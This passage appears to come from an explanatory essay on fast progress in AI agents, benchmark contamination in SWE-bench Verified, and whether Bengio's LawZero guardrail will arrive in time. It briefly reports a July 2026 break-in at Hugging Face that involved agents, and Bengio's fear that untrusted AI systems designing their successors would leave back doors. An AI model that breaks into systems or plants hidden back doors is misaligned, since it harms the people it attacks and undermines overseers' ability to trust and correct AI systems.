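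Agents have advanced much faster. According to Time, the best AI model at the beginning of 2024 solved 2% of a set of real software engineering problems, and the best in December solved 71.7%. Those figures somewhat exaggerate the improvement if developers had also fitted these models to the test. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wants to retire SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of this kind. OpenAI found in February 2026 that some models had seen the test's problems in training and that many of the problems it audited had faulty marking. But the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks, because the agents needed skills that a model unable to use a web page plainly lacked.

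Whether LawZero is too late depends partly on whether people are waiting for the guardrail or the agent. A guardrail that arrived in 2027 or 2028 could still be useful, as companies will presumably go on using agents that they don't fully trust. The agent is more urgent, and Bengio expects it to take years. Even the guardrail may come too late if companies first let untrusted systems design their successors, because it might not find the back doors that Bengio fears such systems would leave. In his interview with CBS News, he called for a halt to ever more capable AI, which would also give LawZero time to catch up.
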